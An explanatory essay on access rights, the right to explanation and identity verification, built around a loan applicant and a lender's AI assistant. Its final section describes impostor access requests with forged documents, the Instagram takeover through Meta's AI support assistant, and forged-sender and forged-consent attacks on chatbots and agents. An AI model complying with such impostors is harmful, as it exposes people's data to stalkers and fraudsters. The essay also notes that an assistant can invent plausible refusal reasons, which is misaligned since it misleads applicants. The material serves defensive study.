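Suppose somebody makes a freedom of information request for reports of anti-social behaviour directed at their own home. Any such reports would be their personal data, because their address relates to them. The authority can refuse to confirm or deny that it has any, and doesn't have to weigh the public interest. It should then treat the request as a subject access request and tell the person that it is doing so. They can then get an answer privately without making a second request. If they insist on a freedom of information answer, the authority has up to 20 working days to send a formal refusal, which should also explain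 that an answer under data protection law will follow.

In the second example, someone complained to the council about a neighbour and now wants to know how the investigation went. As in Armstrong's case, what they already know makes no difference. The council can refuse to confirm or deny the complaint, because confirming it would reveal to everyone else that the neighbour was under investigation. A subject access request would help less here. It could give the person data about themselves, such as their own complaint, but much of the investigation would be about the neighbour.

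The ICO also has a template for replying to people who ask for their own data through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes both the request and the reply. In it, the ICO refers to "any information we may hold", explains that a public website is not a suitable place to send it, and gives an email address. This redirects the person without confirming or denying that the ICO holds their data, and a chat assistant could use almost the same words. A drawback is that the person has to submit the request again.

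### California and US health records

California gives residents a right to know what personal information larger businesses have collected about them, including the specific pieces of information. A business has 45 days to respond and can extend this to 90. Some data is dangerous to send even to the right person, and the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act address this problem, which the GDPR leaves mostly to judgement.

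A business must never send certain values in reply to such a request, including Social Security and driving licence numbers, financial account numbers, passwords, security answers and unique biometric data. But it must still tell the person which of these it has, in enough detail to be useful. The regulations give the example of a business that says it collects "unique biometric data including a fingerprint scan" without sending the scan. An assistant could follow the same rule by confirming to a verified customer that the lender has a passport number on file without displaying it.

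If someone asks for specific pieces of information and the business can't verify their identity, it must not disclose the information, and must tell them that it couldn't verify who they are. It then has to consider whether it can at least tell them which categories of information it has collected.

California is also more lenient about chat messages. If somebody makes a request by a route the business hasn't designated, the business can either treat it as properly made or tell the person how to make it properly. The ICO would probably expect more than a redirect. Maria would gain little from any of this if her lender were Californian, because the Act excludes information covered by the federal financial privacy law, and that law covers most of a loan file.

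The privacy rule of HIPAA, the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, gives patients a separate right to inspect and copy the records that health providers and insurers use to make decisions about them, with some exceptions such as psychotherapy notes. The provider has 30 days to respond and can extend this once by another 30. It may require a written request if it has told patients so. A provider that refuses must explain why in writing and describe how to complain. If it doesn't have the record but knows who does, it must tell the patient where to ask. The rule covers providers, insurers and those working for them, so it doesn't apply to most consumer health apps or a general-purpose chatbot.

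### When silence towards the data subject is lawful

Sometimes the law lets an organisation refuse to confirm or deny that it holds a person's data, even to that person once they have proved who they are. The clearest case is a criminal investigation. Part 3 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 covers police forces and other bodies with law enforcement powers. Section 45(4) allows them to withhold confirmation that they are processing somebody's data, as far as this is necessary and proportionate to avoid obstructing an inquiry or prejudicing the detection of crime, or to protect public security, national security or other people's rights.

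Normally the body must tell the person that it has restricted their rights, and why. Section 45(6) removes that duty too if an explanation would defeat the purpose of the restriction. Telling a suspect that an unnamed restriction applies to them would reveal most of what the police want to hide. The ICO investigates some offences itself. Under its templates, any such restriction is temporary, and staff must write a file note recording how confirmation would harm the investigation.

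The templates also include a reply to a suspect who asks the ICO to erase their data: "There is no information that we are required to erase." This is true whether the ICO holds nothing or holds a file it is entitled to keep. Most people would probably take it to mean that the ICO holds nothing, so the wording only narrowly avoids the lie described earlier.

Maria's lender is not a law enforcement body, but a separate exemption in UK law allows any organisation to withhold confirmation if giving it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. A lender might use this exemption if it suspects money laundering, for example.

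Someone who can't get an answer directly may be able to have a regulator check on their behalf. In the UK, if a law enforcement body restricts a person's access to their personal data, that person can ask the Information Commissioner to check that the restriction was lawful. This works badly for someone who doesn't know about the restriction.

The Court of Justice examined this kind of indirect access in 2023, in the Belgian case C-333/22. A man needed a security clearance to help set up an event in Brussels, and the authorities refused it because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. Belgian law didn't let him ask the police for his data, so he had to go through the regulator for police data, which eventually told him only that it had carried out the necessary checks.

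The Court accepted that a regulator may sometimes have to say no more than that. But it ruled that such a reply is a legally binding decision, which the man must be able to challenge in court, and that the court must be able to examine the reasons and evidence behind it even if he can't see them. When a lender's assistant refuses to answer, there is no comparable check unless staff review its refusals or it tells people where to complain.

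### What a trained model holds

Maria's loan application is a record in a database, and the lender can search for it by name. A language model has no such records. During training, a developer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well, and no particular group of them corresponds to Maria. Models can still reproduce some facts about some people. Regulators and lawyers disagree about whether this means the developer holds personal data in the model and must confirm it.

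In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models can't contain personal data, as Denmark's had a year earlier. On this view nobody has a right of access to a model's contents, and the law applies only to what the finished service produces. *The right of access to large language models* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, rejects this argument. It compares a model to a photograph of a page, which contains the text even though no single pixel contains a letter. A model can give Donald Trump's date of birth because the date appeared so often in its training data, but it will hold no such information about most people.

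The European Data Protection Board weakened the Hamburg view in December 2024, when it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (January 2026), from the French regulator CNIL, builds on that opinion. It treats data subjects' rights as applying both to training data and to any model that is not anonymous, which generally includes large language models. The CNIL accepts that a developer often can't find everything a model has memorised about one person, but it still expects the developer to answer.

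| What the developer can establish | What it should tell the person |
|---|---|
| The model has memorised their data | That it has, with examples of outputs containing the data if they ask for a copy |
| It can neither find memorised data nor rule it out | That the model may have memorised data about them |
| The same, but it still has training data that includes them | That it used their data for training and the model may have memorised it |
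| It can't identify the person at all | That it can't, and what further details would help |

The middle two replies leave open whether the model contains the information, as a refusal to confirm or deny would, but here the developer doesn't know and tells the person so.

The CNIL recommends that developers prepare a set of prompts to check whether a model has retained somebody's data. It also mentions membership inference, which a developer can use to answer the person concerned. That person can also supply prompts that they believe draw out their data. None of these tests is conclusive, since a model can produce a plausible fact about somebody without having retained their data.

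VISCHER is warier of letting people choose the prompts, because these might produce damaging statements that the company's own use of the model would never have generated. It argues that each company should answer according to how it uses the model. A company that uses a model only to translate documents or summarise records it supplies takes no personal data from the model, so it has nothing to report about the model. This seems right for the lender, whose assistant is supposed to answer from loan files, but it would be a poor excuse for a developer whose chatbot answers questions about anyone.

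The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have helped companies that take this kind of position. Under it, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person. The member states chose to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White (2026) in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The right to know is far less disputed for data stored outside the model itself. The CNIL notes that when a system looks things up in a connected database, it is technically possible to find a person's data there and give them access. Whoever added the database has to answer requests for that data, so Maria should ask the lender about her loan file, not the company that trained the model. The same reasoning applies to the memories some assistants keep about a user between conversations, because these are ordinary stored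 text linked to an account.

Access requests typically also cover chat logs, according to VISCHER, which expects people to use such requests to find out what a company's employees have typed about them into an internal chatbot. The lender's logs may include the conversation in which Maria's former partner asked about her. That conversation is about both of them, so the lender would have to consider his rights before giving her a copy. If an assistant checks only the loan database before telling a verified customer that the lender holds nothing about her, it could easily be wrong.

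The assistant is a poor source for any of these answers because it can't inspect its own training data and may have no access to the logs. If Maria asks what it knows about her and it replies, "I don't have any information about you," that may be accurate about the current conversation, but she still won't know what the lender or the developer holds.

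## The right to an explanation and the right to contest a decision

Suppose the lender responds to Maria's access request by sending her a copy of her file. It contains her address, her employer, a credit score of 512 and an annual income of £14,000. She earns £41,000, but somebody at the lender swapped the digits.

Maria can now see the mistake, but the file doesn't show whether income had anything to do with the refusal. She needs the lender's reasons, because if it turned her down for moving house four times in two years, correcting the income would change nothing.

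Reasons alone could mislead her just as badly. "Insufficient income for the amount requested" accurately describes what the scoring system found, and someone on £41,000 who had asked for a large loan might well believe it and give up. With both the file and the reasons, she has a good argument, but the lender can ignore it unless she also has a right to a review. A review without the file and the reasons is also weak, because an employee who runs the same score on the same £14,000 will get the same result.

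Lenders often advise rejected applicants on how to succeed next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this recourse and distinguish it from contestability, which means giving people information they can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct. If the lender tells Maria it would have approved her with £10,000 more income, she may start looking for a better-paid job even though she already earns enough.

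*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may get no reasons, get reasons they can't check, have evidence but nowhere to take it, face a reviewer who applies no clear standard, or win and see no correction. If an assistant only refuses, Maria gets no reasons, and her challenge fails at the first point.

### The €10 phone contract

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, that she was not creditworthy enough.

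CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. By then it had sent her a score and explained that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score.

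That ruling was final, but the City of Vienna refused CK's request to enforce it. The city thought the company had met its duty, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court had to decide exactly what information the company must give her.

An expert appointed by the court thought CK should get the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information sent to CK showed that she had very good credit, while the actual assessment had concluded that she couldn't be relied on to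 pay €10 a month.

The Court of Justice, which the Austrian court asked for guidance, ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The Court reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and that they can't do either properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

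For the same reason, handing over an algorithm is not enough. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company still has this duty when its system is complicated, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Whether this would help Maria depends largely on the wording. She would not notice the swapped digits if told "we would have approved you with £10,000 more", but she would notice them at once if told "we would have approved you with an income above £24,000", because she knows she earns more than that.

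The Court treated the data and the reasons as separate entitlements. CK could use the ordinary right of access to check that the data was correct and to get the profile the company had sent to the phone operator. If that profile differed from the one the company had shown her, the company also had to explain how it had reached the real result.

Austrian law had excluded access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule, because it requires weighing the interests case by case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

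A company can therefore claim secrecy, but it can't decide whether its own claim is valid. If an EU lender instructs its assistant to say only that its scoring method is proprietary, applicants will take that claim as final. Contesting the claim can also be slow. CK was still in litigation over what the company had to tell her more than five years after winning a final ruling.

### When a score counts as a decision

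This right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice applied this to credit scores in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to agree, carry out or end a contract with the person. In such cases, a credit agency can't avoid the rules by arguing that it only supplies a number and the lender decides.

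If Maria's lender were in the EU and bought her score from an agency, she might therefore be entitled to an explanation from the agency. It wouldn't help her much if the lender's assistant explained only that the lender follows the score.

British courts don't have to follow the 2025 judgment, although the UK's version of the regulation is close to the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate more kinds of decision, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

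### Whether explanations teach people to cheat

Lenders and platforms have a serious argument for saying less. A fraud check works partly because fraudsters don't know what triggers it. If a lender explains that it flagged an application because three others had come from the same phone, the next fraudster will use a different phone, and honest borrowers will bear the cost of the fraud. A criminal gang could also submit many applications and compare the explanations to work out the rules, much as an attacker can extract a record by comparing a series of refusals. HMRC made a similar argument and lost because it had no evidence, but another organisation might have some.

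The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the argument on 4 April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summaries, Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them personally, which cost them a significant part of their income. The Ola drivers wanted information about how the company allocated journeys and about two profiles it kept on them, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile".

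The drivers largely won. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that Uber argued humans had reviewed its decisions, but the court found these reviews were only symbolic. The court also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (the title is inaccurate, as the case was about data rights) adds that the court rejected the companies' argument that disclosing information about fraud allegations would undermine their security.

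The rulings settled the companies' obligations to these drivers, but they didn't measure how much fraud an explanation causes. The Court of Justice later left more room for secrecy by having an authority or court weigh each claim. Still, the cases show that silence mainly harms innocent drivers. A driver who has committed fraud already knows what he did, while an innocent driver can't begin to answer the accusation until he hears which trips Uber objected to. Disclosure does carry some risk, because it tells a guilty driver which of his tricks Uber noticed.

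How much an explanation helps a cheat depends on the detail it contains:

| Detail | Use for evading the check | Use for correcting an error |
|---|---|---|
| Facts on file, such as income | Little, since applicants know their own income | High: Maria spots the swapped digits |
| The incident behind an accusation, such as a particular trip | Some: it shows which trick the company noticed | High: the driver can produce a receipt or a message |
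| The main reasons for the decision | Little if the company verifies the facts, more if people can fake them | High |
| Exact weights and cut-offs | High for facts that people can fake | Limited, mostly to borderline cases |
| Fraud signals, such as a shared phone | High | Limited, unless the signal misfired |

For the middle rows, the harm from disclosure depends mostly on whether people can change what they report without changing the truth behind it. An applicant who learns that the lender dislikes large debts and pays some off becomes a safer borrower, so disclosure does little damage. But an applicant who learns that the lender never checks the employer's name can invent an employer, so the lender should probably start checking.

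The hardest cases are in the last row. Students in a shared house may all apply from one phone, and the lender could wrongly take them for a gang. They couldn't correct the error without knowing about the signal, but revealing it in a chat window would help real gangs. In such cases, it helps if an authority or court can see the details and decide how much to pass on.

None of these arguments justifies refusing to say whether a decision exists, once the lender has verified who is asking. Loan applicants know that they applied, and the lender has normally told them the result.

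### How other laws compare

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more direct right. Under Article 18(8), a borrower whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask for an explanation, human intervention, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. *The Hollow Explanation*, a 2026 post on the blog SmarterArticles, points out that this right applies if automation is merely involved in the assessment, whereas the GDPR right requires a decision based solely on automated processing. A lender therefore can't avoid the Directive by having an employee approve each score.

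Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer makes using the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring but not fraud detection. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An amending law published nine days before that date postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and for credit scoring these now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for a refused loan, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive will usually matter more.

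The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has long had one for credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse-action notice giving the principal reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In 2022 and 2023, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars warning lenders that a model's complexity didn't excuse them from giving reasons. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the duty in the statute remained, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

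Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It keeps a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data and meaningful human review, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. The law therefore gives a rejected person some form of all three things that Maria needs.

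California's privacy agency finalised regulations on automated decisions in 2025 and gave businesses already using such systems until 1 January 2027 to comply. Like the state's right to know, the regulations would be of little help to Maria.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can learn | Review or correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | The procedure and principles actually applied | Human intervention and a right to contest |
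| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments involving automated processing | How the assessment worked, including its logic and risks | Review of the assessment and the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in Article 86 itself |
| US credit law | Refused credit, automated or not | The principal reasons | People can dispute errors under separate credit-reporting law |
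| Colorado SB 26-189 | Important decisions that automated tools materially influence | A plain-language explanation | Correction and human review |
| California regulations | Significant decisions in which technology largely replaces human judgement | The logic used and the outcome | An opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal to a human |

### Whether the explanations reveal errors

An explanation can satisfy all of these laws and still leave the person unable to tell whether the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines the standard methods for explaining a model, which mostly work by changing the inputs slightly and observing the output. Suppose such a method shows that Maria's chance of approval would rise if she asked for a larger loan. That looks absurd, and it suggests that the model is wrong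 about somebody whose details resemble hers, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong about her.

They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The simplest is proof that the lender used a wrong fact. If the lender's model approves Maria once the correct figure of £41,000 is entered, the lender must either change its decision or doubt its model. Another is relevant evidence that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a new job.

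The last is disagreement between equally good models. A lender could usually have trained many models that perform about as well as the one it chose. Suppose it trained 100, of which 70 would refuse Maria and 30 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Unless the lender has some reason to prefer the model it uses, that model has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Lenders are unlikely to volunteer that figure, and training the extra models would cost money.

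Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about counterfactual explanations, the "we would have approved you if" kind that the Court of Justice suggested. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and the lender chooses which to send. It can cite a higher income and leave out a counterfactual that would expose discrimination. A hiring model might reject a woman who isn't white and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Detecting this requires testing combinations as well as single characteristics, which soon becomes impractical because ten characteristics have 1,023 possible combinations.

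Both papers propose letting people ask a limited number of what-if questions. Maria could enter £41,000 and see whether the answer changes. The fraud argument applies here too, since each question can halve the range in which a cut-off might lie. Ten questions would be enough to find an income threshold between £0 and £100,000 to within about £100. This hardly matters for a lender that checks payslips, but it would encourage people to lie to one that accepts whatever they type.

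Even testing whether an explanation is true to the model is difficult. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 95% chance of refusal because of a missed payment and a high debt, and either problem alone would give 90%. The lender's explanation mentions only the missed payment. One of these tests measures whether the stated reason is enough to produce the result, and it nearly is, since the missed payment alone gives 90%. Another measures whether the result depends on that reason, and it hardly does, since the chance is still 90% without the missed payment. An applicant who fixed only the missed payment would probably be refused again.

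There is less evidence on what happens in real disputes. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained some evidence about how the system had behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). Stewart doesn't claim that the evidence caused the success, because strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The coding makes this problem worse, because one researcher classified every case and counted borderline ones as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a sign of a strong case. In all six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access but lost because US law shields platforms from liability.

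A right to human review depends on the reviewer being willing to overrule the machine. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions, some with a visual explanation of the AI's bias. Those who saw it made significantly fairer decisions, but it didn't significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The study was small and concerned parole rather than lending, but a reviewer who sees Maria's score of 512 first may find it hard to set aside.

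### What an assistant can truthfully explain

The assistant in the lender's chat window is usually a different program from the one that scored Maria, and it has no access to how that program reached its result. If she asks why the lender turned her down, the assistant can easily write a convincing paragraph about low income and a short credit history, because those are common reasons for refusing loans. Maria couldn't tell this paragraph from a real explanation, but it would not describe the principles "actually applied", and it might lead her to fix the wrong problem.

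Giving the assistant her file doesn't solve this. The file contains her data but not the reasons for the decision, so the assistant would be inventing them. It would see an income of £14,000 and might infer that she earned too little, when the scoring system had marked her down for something else.

The assistant can still tell anyone who asks what kinds of information the lender considers, whether an automated system makes the decision, and how to request the reasons and a review. None of this depends on Maria's record, so it can give the same answer to her former partner and the script. It should say "I can't see lending decisions or the reasons for them" rather than "I can't see why we declined you," which confirms that the lender declined her.

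If Maria pastes her refusal letter into the chat, the assistant can explain the terms in it, provided it makes clear that it is only explaining the letter and has no other information about the decision. It shouldn't confirm that the letter is genuine, since anyone could paste in a forged one to see how the assistant responds.

Once the lender has verified Maria's identity, the assistant can pass on the reasons the lender recorded when it made the decision. It should stay close to the recorded wording. If it turns "insufficient income for the amount requested" into "you don't earn enough", she loses the hint that a smaller loan might have succeeded.

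When she replies that she earns £41,000, the assistant should record that she disputes the figure, tell her how to send a payslip, and pass the dispute to someone with the authority to correct the file and reconsider the loan. The assistant can't truthfully tell her that the correction will change the result unless the lender has rerun the scoring system with the right income.

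## Proving who is asking

When Maria Lopez asks a lender's AI assistant what the lender holds about her, she is making a lawful request that the lender must answer. Her former partner could attack by sending the same message in her name. Careful wording of refusals defeats many probing attacks, but it doesn't help here, because an impostor who passes as Maria gets everything she would get.

### Claims, facts, accounts and authority

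"Proving your identity" can mean several different things, and they are not equally hard to fake.

| What the requester does | Example | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims an identity | "I'm Maria Lopez" | Anyone |
| Knows facts about the person | Her date of birth, or how much she asked to borrow | Her former partner, or somebody with leaked data |
| Controls an account or contact detail | Logs in, or reads back a code sent to her phone | Somebody with her password, phone or email |
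| Holds legal authority to act for her | A signed letter of authority or a power of attorney | A forger, if the lender doesn't check |

A person can easily have control of Maria's account or authority to act for her without having both. Her solicitor may have a right to see her file without knowing any of her passwords, and her former partner may know her password but have no right to see anything.

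An identity check can reveal whether a record exists. If the assistant asks for Maria's date of birth and replies, "That doesn't match our records," a stranger learns that Maria has a record and can try other dates. It is safer to give everyone the same reply, such as "If those details match our records, we'll use the contact details we have on file."

That reply doesn't work for people the lender has never dealt with. They have a right to hear that it holds nothing about them, but the lender has no details to check them against. If it tells anyone who asks that it has nothing on Maria Lopez, her former partner could find that out too. One solution is to ask the requester to prove control of an email address, then disclose only what the lender holds under that address. The answer might miss an application made from another address, so the lender should explain what it searched.

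### Experiments with false access requests

Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, tested whether an attacker could use the right of access to steal somebody's data. Knerr agreed to be the target. Pavur, her fiancé, opened an email account in her name and sent a standard letter to about 150 organisations. He started with only her name, phone numbers and email addresses that anyone could find or guess. In the letter, he reminded the organisations of the one-month deadline, hinted at a data breach, and offered identity documents only through a "secure, online portal", which many smaller organisations don't have.

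Just over half of the organisations held data about Knerr. Of those, about a quarter (about 20 organisations) sent sensitive data without checking who was asking, and another 15% asked only for evidence that the researchers considered easy to steal or forge. About 40% asked for something the attacker couldn't provide, most often a login or a message from her registered email address. A few mistook the letter for a deletion request and deleted her account. The law blog Inside Privacy mistakenly reported the quarter as a share of all the companies surveyed.

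One education company sent Knerr's full US Social Security number. A security firm sent passwords of hers that it had collected from earlier breaches, and these still worked on at least ten of her accounts, including her online bank. Pavur and Knerr used what they learned from the first 75 organisations to make the letters to the other 75 more convincing.

About two-thirds of the organisations that replied revealed whether Knerr had used their services, and these included dating sites. Many organisations that kept her data safe had therefore already confirmed or denied that it existed.

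Some companies relaxed strict identity checks when the attacker pushed back. A large gaming company asked for a login, then sent the data anyway when the attacker claimed to have forgotten the password. A British rail operator first asked for a copy of a passport but then accepted a postmarked envelope.

In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (2019), Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues tried a stronger attack that included forged documents. They impersonated two of their co-authors to 55 organisations, and 15 handed over the target's data. All 15 were among the 41 organisations that handled requests by hand. The other 14 made people log in to a web page to request their data, and none of them disclosed any.

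The simplest and most successful email trick was to register the target's usual email name with a different provider. In a small trial, all five organisations that received a message from such an address replied to it. When 13 organisations asked for an identity card, the researchers edited an image of one to show the target's name, date of birth and a photo from social media, and seven organisations accepted it.

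Four of the five financial organisations in this experiment leaked data, whereas Pavur and Knerr had the impression that banks did better than most. Both samples were small, but Pavur and Knerr didn't forge identity documents, which may explain the difference. Their result therefore offers little reassurance to a lender that relies on emailed photos of identity cards.

Impostors can also abuse the right to correct a record. One financial company sent the data only to the target's online account and home address, so the researchers never saw it. They then asked the company to delete the target's phone number and change an entry about education, and the company confirmed the changes. Deleting the number would have removed one way to verify the next request.

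The researchers told the vulnerable organisations how to improve. Two years later, Di Martino, Meers and colleagues retested 40 of the organisations for *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (2022), using registered letters and altered identity cards in the names of five volunteers. Seventeen of the 40 released data, compared with 15 of 41 in the first test. Eight of the original 15 failed again, and nine organisations failed for the first time, including three that had ignored the earlier request.

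The two results aren't strictly comparable, because organisations may check letters less carefully than emails. *GDPiRated* (2019), an experiment that used both, found weaker checks on letters. But the second experiment shows that a warning often isn't enough. One organisation asked the researchers to log in, and when they withdrew the request instead, it offered to send the data anyway.

### Attacks on AI support agents

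Those experiments mostly fooled people who were processing requests by hand. In 2026 hackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Telegram users began sharing instructions on 31 May for making the assistant add a new email address to someone else's account during a password reset. Hackers briefly defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account.

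By then, the campaign had been running for nearly seven weeks and may have affected up to 20,225 accounts, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure. The hackers could have read private messages as well as contact details.

The account recovery tool sent password reset links to email addresses without checking that they belonged to the account's owner. A more cautious chatbot might have stopped some of the attacks, but the tool itself should have rejected unverified addresses, whatever anyone told the chatbot. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* reports that Meta disabled the tool and promised to fix the check before relaunching it.

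Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code in addition to the password, were safe from this takeover. Meta's automated support had let the impostors in, and CyberInsider adds that owners who lost their accounts complained that Meta often sent them to automated systems, with little access to human staff, which made it hard to get their accounts back.

Other attacks rely on a forged sender. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) reports that the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire made a chatbot treat him as a genuine customer by faking the "from" address on an email. An attacker can also claim authority instead of an identity. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, includes a caller who says a manager has approved a change of email address.

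*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) describes a more elaborate attack, in which the attacker forges the data subject's consent. The attacker poses as a patient who has lost their phone and is writing from a friend's, and consents to the friend receiving the diagnosis. The attacker then asks for the diagnosis as the friend. To defend against this, the agent ignores forwarded consent, asks the data subject directly, and accepts an answer only from that person's authenticated account.

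### How much proof an organisation may demand

Article 12(6) of the GDPR lets an organisation ask for more information to confirm somebody's identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who they are. If Maria has logged in to her account, the lender will usually have no such doubts, so it can't routinely demand a passport. The regulation's preamble also says that organisations shouldn't keep personal data solely to respond to possible future requests, so the lender can't store a photo of every applicant for that purpose.

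The regulation doesn't list acceptable kinds of proof. Lauradoux and Santos (2022), in *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights*, complained that national regulators gave conflicting advice and that some asked for unnecessary documents themselves. *GDPR*, a heise online report on a later review involving 30 supervisory authorities, lists unjustified demands for identity documents among the obstacles people face.

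California's regulations are more specific, and require stronger proof for more detailed data. If somebody without an account asks which categories of information a business has collected, the business may match two pieces of information they provide against its records. If they ask for the specific pieces of information, the business may match three, and must also get a declaration they have signed under penalty of perjury. These rules work well for a shop but less well for a lender, because Maria's former partner could learn that she had applied for a loan from even a category such as "loan applications". He could probably supply all three facts, though he would have to lie under penalty of perjury.

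Asking for too much proof creates new risks. If the lender has never seen Maria's passport, it can't compare a copy with anything, and it then holds another sensitive document that it could lose. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Authentication for Data Subject Rights Enforcement* (2024) warns that a criminal could use such a copy to impersonate her. In California, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) found that 45 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, asked for more sensitive information to verify requests from people who wanted to know what data the companies already had about them.

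Identity documents don't stop every attacker. Lauradoux (2022) points out in *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* that a government can forge official papers or use copies it already holds. Demanding documents can also shut out genuine requesters who have no passport or driving licence, or who left their papers behind when they fled a violent home.

### The price of a stricter check

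Suppose the lender gets 10,000 requests, of which 100 (1%) come from impostors and 9,900 from genuine requesters. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| | Light check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of impostors who pass | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected false disclosures | 5 | 0.5 |
| Share of genuine requesters blocked | 2% | 15% |
| Wrongful refusals | 198 | 1,485 |

The strict check prevents 4.5 false disclosures on average but causes 1,287 more wrongful refusals, or 286 for each false disclosure it prevents. The strict check is therefore better only if a false disclosure does more than 286 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

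A strict identity check almost certainly isn't worth it for a customer's newsletter preferences. It is easily worth it for the new address of somebody hiding from a violent partner, because a single false disclosure could get them killed. Maria's loan file is somewhere in between. Much depends on how a wrongful refusal would affect her, since a week's delay is annoying but missing the deadline for a legal challenge could be serious.

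The share of impostors matters just as much. For each false disclosure it prevented, the strict check would cause only 26 wrongful refusals if the share rose to 10%, but nearly 2,900 if it fell to 0.1%. The share can also change quickly, for example when instructions for an attack start circulating on Telegram.

A lender can't easily measure any of these rates. In interviews with Di Martino and colleagues, staff at organisations said that some people stopped replying when asked for proof of identity. Some of them may have been impostors stopped by the check, but others may have been genuine people who gave up. A lender that counted them all as blocked attacks would think its check was much better than it is.

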